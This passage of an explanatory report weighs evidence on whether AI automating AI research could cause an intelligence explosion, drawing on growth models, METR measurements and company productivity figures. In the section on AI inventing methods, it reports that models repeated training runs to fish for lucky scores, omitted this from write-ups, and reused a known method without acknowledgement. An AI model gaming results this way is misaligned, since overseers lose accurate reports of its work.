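- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the output from each unit of inference compute on the tasks AI can already do. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, so within a single task, quantity can still replace quality.

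Both improve as AI technology, *A*, improves. A 1 per cent rise in *A* raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ (mu) per cent. With chips and human staff fixed and σ below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

- Efficiency returns, λη/β, are above 1.
- Capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), are above 1.

Efficiency returns are the familiar *r*, applied to inference efficiency. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table's last column doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In the long run, the lower of the two determines the acceleration, however high the other is.

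Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to people take up a growing share of the real cost of research and eventually determine how fast it proceeds, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only capability improves fast enough, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Research output then can't exceed the sum of what the AI workforce and the human staff would produce, which is why the first column of the table stops at 11.

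In this model, progress can accelerate without end even though AI never takes over every task, because the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking towards zero. An intelligence explosion therefore does not require full automation.

These conditions apply to the long run. Before then, research could speed up a lot just because AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. If AI labour is 1,000 times the human staff, raising AI's share of the tasks from half to 99 per cent raises research output from 4 to 930, without any gain in efficiency. Companies might have that much AI labour if Chan and colleagues are right that one developer could run millions of AI researchers.

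### Efficiency returns close to the threshold

Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate is the continuous growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year (2.5-fold annual growth), divided by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year (2.4-fold).

In the model, a fall of about 6 per cent in efficiency returns would be enough to rule out an explosion. Tadepalli therefore suggests that a government trying to slow AI progress could target efficiency rather than capability.

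Reasonable changes to the inputs move the estimate by much more than 6 per cent. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published rates, with half the weight on inference prices. One of the other three, the rate of progress that doesn't depend on the scale of training, is only 0.09 a year. Without it, the average would be 1.08 and efficiency returns would be 1.26.

The choice of workforce matters even more. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year, which would put efficiency returns above 4. Growth that slow is outside the simulation's range for research effort, which runs from 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

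### Estimating capability from the length of tasks

Nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the overall shares. Tadepalli instead uses the length of tasks, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

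The calculation has five steps:

1. The time horizon of the best models doubled every 131 days from 2023, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). That is a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year, or about sevenfold.
2. Larger training runs produced some of this growth, and a software intelligence explosion rules them out. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent to software by comparing the growth of training compute (4.5-fold a year) with an estimate of algorithmic progress (3.6-fold).
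3. Longer horizons bring more tasks within reach, but how many depends on how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. From METR's own set of tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. This corresponds to an exponent of 1.31, so the human-only share shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16, or by about 69 per cent a year.
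4. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research rises at a rate of 1.16 ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 2.97.
5. Dividing by the growth of research effort gives capability returns of 2.97 ÷ 0.86 = 3.45.

At this rate, each time the total research done so far doubles, the human-only share falls to about two-fifths of its previous size and the ceiling rises 11-fold. Actual research output rises by less, because it also needs enough AI labour to approach the ceiling.

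The 95 per cent interval, 0.60 to 8.22, includes values below the threshold. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had included all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent would be 0.52 and capability returns would be about 1.4. Nobody has measured σ for research tasks, and the value of 0.61 comes from a model of how AI automation affects the economy. Setting σ to 0 would lower capability returns to about 1.3. Capability returns would stay above the threshold after either change alone, but both together would lower them to about 0.5, which is below it.

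A more basic problem is that the model assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but METR reports that among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real research because they are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If the last human-only tasks are hard because they require judgement or knowledge that nobody has written down, the time horizon could keep doubling while AI still couldn't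 do them.

Time horizons have become harder to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026 METR had new results, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that update, puts the horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. The faster doubling would raise capability returns to about 4.1.

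### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

In Tadepalli's simulation, 200,000 random draws of the six inputs gave these results:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The central estimates for efficiency and capability are both above 1. The efficiency condition holds in 56 per cent of draws and the capability condition in 85 per cent, but they hold together in slightly less than half. Looking at either condition alone would therefore make an explosion seem more likely than it is in the model.

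The 49 per cent is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges would have produced a different share. For example, leaving the scale-independent rate out of the efficiency average would raise the share of draws that pass the efficiency test from 56 to about 70 per cent. The data are also too noisy for a precise probability, and they describe past AI development, when people did most of the research.

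Uncertainty about efficiency matters most for two reasons. Its central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so a modest correction in either direction could change the outcome, and the four published rates behind that estimate differ by more than a factor of ten. Capability starts so far above the threshold that most corrections would leave it above. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion, and learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove only 24 per cent.

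Tadepalli counts only acceleration that continues indefinitely, so some of the 37 per cent of draws in which only capability passes could still include a large but temporary acceleration as AI takes over more tasks.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It omits experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

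The model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which could make it too pessimistic. Capability covers only tasks that people can already do, so an AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task. Superhuman research judgement is prominent in some other forecasts, including *AI 2027*.

The growth rates also come from different periods. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly from late 2022, but inference prices only from April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing one by the other is reliable only if both rates were steady throughout.

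Finally, η and μ stay constant at every level of technology, so each doubling of the time horizon removes 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. The last few tasks could be much harder to automate than this implies. If 5 per cent of tasks always needed people, progress could not accelerate for ever. But with σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research would still be about 2,200 times what the human staff could do alone, so progress could accelerate a great deal before the acceleration ended.

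### Feedback from chips and the wider economy

The bottleneck could also matter less if AI speeds up more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

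In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

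These figures depend on setting σ to 1, which means that human-only tasks never impose a ceiling. Tadepalli's capability condition, which requires the human-only share to shrink fast enough, would then hold automatically. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider such bottlenecks important. They show separately that growth can still be explosive with σ below 1 if AI takes on new tasks fast enough, which is the same idea as Tadepalli's condition. Chan and colleagues call the evidence indirect, because nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

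The hardware and economic loops are not part of a software intelligence explosion, but they make some form of acceleration more likely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

### Weak links and slow acceleration

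Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation behind most of these models, expects human tasks to slow the process much more. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat tasks as links in a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. They set σ at 0.3. At that value, Tadepalli's formula would limit research to 27 times the human level with 90 per cent of research tasks automated, compared with about 370 times at his own value of 0.61.

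Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a third of the American economy, roughly half of all paid work. With σ at 0.3, total output would rise by only 18 per cent. That figure assumes output from the other tasks stays fixed, so the gain would be larger if displaced workers moved into them. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple even if no workers moved.

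Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence also suggests that automating new tasks is important. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives a small example of the same problem in research. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

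Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate seen across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a rough calculation with the same starting growth rate and strength of feedback, but without the changing bottleneck, income becomes infinite after 23 years instead of about 40.

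Jones and Tonetti show how much weak links can delay an explosion, not that weak links prevent one. Their dates are for the whole economy, where ideas get harder to find much faster than they seem to in AI software. AI research is also mostly digital, so AI may take over its tasks sooner than nursing or electrical repairs.

The historical estimates are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that in American business as a whole, the productivity of machines grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. That gap falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply.

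In the slower scenario, they also compare an economy that eventually automates every task with one in which people always do 3 per cent of tasks. Growth explodes in the first and ends up very low in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

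## How much AI systems now contribute to AI research

The estimates so far infer the strength of the feedback from research that people did, mostly before AI could help much. AI systems now do part of the research at the leading companies, which provides some direct evidence. It is easy to misread, because reports often mix up three quantities:

- The share of work is the proportion of code, experiments or projects that AI systems carry out.
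- The productivity gain is how much more a researcher produces with AI than without it.
- The gain in pace is how much faster algorithms improve as a result.

AI can increase the amount of code a company writes by more than it increases research productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Using a standard economic formula, METR (2026) calculated that eight times the code would make researchers about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive, if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else.

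Research also needs compute for experiments. If compute is fixed and labour has Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third, a 2.8-fold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of 2.8^⅓, or 1.4. Algorithms then improve 1.4 times as fast if λ is 1, and 1.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

| Quantity | Size in the example |
|---|---|
| Code written by AI | More than 80 per cent |
| Code per engineer | 8 times |
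| Researcher productivity | 2.8 times |
| Research effort, including compute | 1.4 times |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

The 2.8 figure is based on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. These fixes count towards AI's share of the work, but they weren't urgent enough for anyone to have made them before. But AI also helps with tasks besides coding, so the true productivity gain could be higher than 2.8.

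### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close the feedback is to sustaining acceleration by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues' benchmark study to combine a model's results on many tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026. One point is a small step, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

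The calculation applies their total-elasticity test, with three inputs:

1. *r* is about 1, on their estimate from the growth of AI companies.
2. Each doubling of training compute raises the index by about 4.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
3. The last input is how much one point on the index raises research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they work out how large it would have to be.

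When *r* is 1, a 15 per cent gain in efficiency makes further progress harder by an amount that takes 15 per cent more research effort to offset. If a model one point better makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, progress therefore keeps up its pace or accelerates, even with no more staff or chips. (These are continuous rates. As an ordinary percentage, the threshold is nearer 17.)

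Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with experience since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no net help then. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's researchers have since reported producing four times as much with AI. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold.

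### How much weight the 9 per cent can bear

In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Its starting point matters least. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it, and starting from that result instead of from zero raises the 9 per cent figure only to 10 per cent.

The value of *r* matters much more. The threshold is 15 per cent divided by *r*. With Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimate of 1.89, it falls to 8 per cent, which the reported gain of 9 per cent would already exceed. If *r* is 0.7, the threshold is 22 per cent.

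But the fourfold gain probably overstates the increase in research effort. It comes from a poll, and Cunningham and colleagues think the poll's estimate is very likely too high. It also measures the output of people, while the calculation needs the effect on all research inputs, including compute. If labour has a weight of one-third, quadrupling it raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point. The models also don't match, because the researchers in the poll were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

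Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the missing input, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by the percentage increase in copies of an AI researcher that one point on the index is worth. Older data put that increase at 15 to 30 per cent. If running AI systems takes up a tenth of the budget, one point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Reaching 15 per cent would take at least half the budget. This method relies on estimates from 2023 that combine two separate studies, so it's no more reliable than the first, but it also suggests that the feedback is well below the threshold if *r* is close to 1.

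Both figures are likely to change. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide such a trend. If the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain per point would be 5 per cent in the first half and 12 per cent in the second. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to AI coding also increases the weight of AI in the budget.

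The feedback could therefore strengthen enough to cross the threshold even if the returns to research, *r*, were falling, provided AI became useful to researchers faster than *r* declined. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has published more about AI's share of its research than any other company. Its main figures differ in how it obtained them:

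| Result | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|
| Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March | Its own models rated how far AI had automated each kind of work |
| Researchers produced four times as much with AI | Median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff |
| Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another copy of Claude judged each session |
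| Claude chose a better next step than a researcher in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 51 per cent in November 2025 | Another copy of Claude judged 129 moments from real projects |
| Claude made a small training program run 52 times as fast, up from 3 times in May 2025 | A fixed test with automatic timing |

Chan and colleagues describe the 26 per cent as the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. This share does not measure gains in productivity or pace. If people still do the hardest quarter of each project, the project could take nearly as long as before, even with AI doing the rest.

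Choosing next steps is closer to research judgement. But Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, so the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise since November is more informative, because later models were tested on the same kind of moment.

The last row gives the best but narrowest measurement. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Because the goal is fixed and the scoring is automatic, the test doesn't measure how well a system decides what to work on.

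Several people doubt the fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading of the claim, that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It calls this very unlikely. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median speed-up was threefold, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold. The gain in value can be smaller than the speed-up because AI also changes which tasks people choose to do.

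OpenAI has disclosed less that can be compared over time. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for everything from debugging to running experiments, and that the model post-trained a smaller one, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. The amount of AI-generated text per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but this measures only how much researchers use AI, not how much they benefit from it. Chan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

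### Trials of the productivity gain

Randomised trials don't rely on people's impressions, but they have had other problems. METR (2026) repeated the early 2025 trial with later tools. Programmers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

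METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which every participant used AI, but some had a better model. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

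The calibration lacks a comparison between two models, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for trials of this kind. A 1.8-fold speed-up in research as a whole would bring the feedback to the 15 per cent threshold only if the two models were less than about four points apart on the index. But the trial was a pilot with a single engineering task and an obvious measure of success. Gains in choosing research directions could be far smaller, and the trial didn't test whether faster engineering would speed up a project that was waiting for chips.

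### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

The increase in the pace of progress matters most for an intelligence explosion, and the best evidence on it appeared two months after the calibration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal company data and staff interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

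METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025.

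This is a bigger acceleration than some researchers expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The acceleration is also larger than the 1.2 to 1.4 in the worked example, although the two aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's index reflects more training compute as well as better algorithms, and AI-assisted research probably helps most with well-specified tasks. If software normally accounts for half of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and AI speeds up only software, METR's central figures would mean that software is improving about 2.6 times as fast as before.

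That would be a large effect, but better tools can produce a one-time speed-up even if *r* is well below 1, and Anthropic's staff and compute also kept growing. For an explosion, the faster pace would have to produce a further rise in pace with staff and compute held fixed, and nobody has run that experiment.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of specific bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the case for compounding is hard for outsiders to check.

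### Can AI find new methods by itself?

Productivity gains measure what people achieve with AI's help. Full automation requires AI systems to carry a project from the first idea to a tested result, which they have attempted in several recent studies.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

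On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after adjusting for time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its own in its write-up. A company with thousands of AI researchers like these would need people, or more reliable AI systems, to check every claimed improvement so that it didn't build later work on gains that were only luck.

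Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. So the models struggled to find the improvement themselves, and knowing about it helped, but they still had trouble implementing it.

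Kirgis and colleagues viewed AI's engineering more favourably in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of compute for each question. The questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a type of neural network.

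The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed their own technical problems without human help, but the authors gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents settled on a hypothesis too early. When it failed, they didn't go back but kept narrowing their claims until little was left, with much of their time and compute unused. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) also lists poor judgement of what is worth publishing and uncreative responses to flaws in the research design. Two papers are a very small sample, and some experts told *Nature* that a more tightly controlled system would avoid some of the failures.

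### Tasks with a clear score

AI systems do much better when they have a measurable score to improve. In the PostTrainBench test, agents receive small language models that have had only basic training and try to raise their scores on set benchmarks. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports average scores of 7.5 per cent for the untouched models and 51.1 per cent for versions that human teams had trained. The best agent in September 2025 scored 9.9 per cent, closing about 6 per cent of the gap between those averages. According to Import AI (2026), a system called Locus, built on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7 per cent by August 2026, closing about 85 per cent of the gap.

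One Anthropic experiment suggests that a clear score matters more than whether the agents choose their own experiments. The task was to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Teams of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents devised all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, where improvements in AI training matter most.

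As of November 2026, AI systems still seemed stronger on tasks with verifiable results than on open-ended research. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a new benchmark that gave five models 12 hours for each of 25 research challenges and required them to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell short of the target.

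AI systems cannot yet choose good research questions, and how much this limits the feedback loop depends on where algorithmic progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart and that most progress comes from trying small changes and fixing what breaks, which AI now does well. If so, AI could speed up research a lot before it can choose good questions. But with compute fixed, progress would rely more on rare discoveries on the scale of the Transformer, and tests show little sign that AI systems can make them yet.

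### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues end up with three large unknowns: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how companies divide their research budgets, and how much AI itself contributes to new methods. Their requests go beyond the staff and spending figures that would improve estimates of *r*:

| Data | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Compute for training and post-training models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
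| Efficiency gains measured at several scales of training | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending on experiments and on running AI researchers, by area and year | How much weight each input has, and how fast AI's share is rising |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Whether effort is growing as fast as the separate inputs suggest |
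| Trials that randomly assign stronger and weaker models | How much one point of capability adds to productivity |
| Results from AI systems, people and mixed teams on real training problems, at equal cost | What AI can contribute without people |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | Whether AI finds improvements or mainly implements them |
| Interviews with research staff | Which parts of research AI still does badly |

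The trials and the spending on AI researchers would improve the calibration most, because they bear directly on the input we have almost no evidence about. Repeating them for each new model would show whether the 9 per cent is rising and how quickly.

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold some of this information. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard measures to governments and independent auditors, who could check them without giving the details to competitors.
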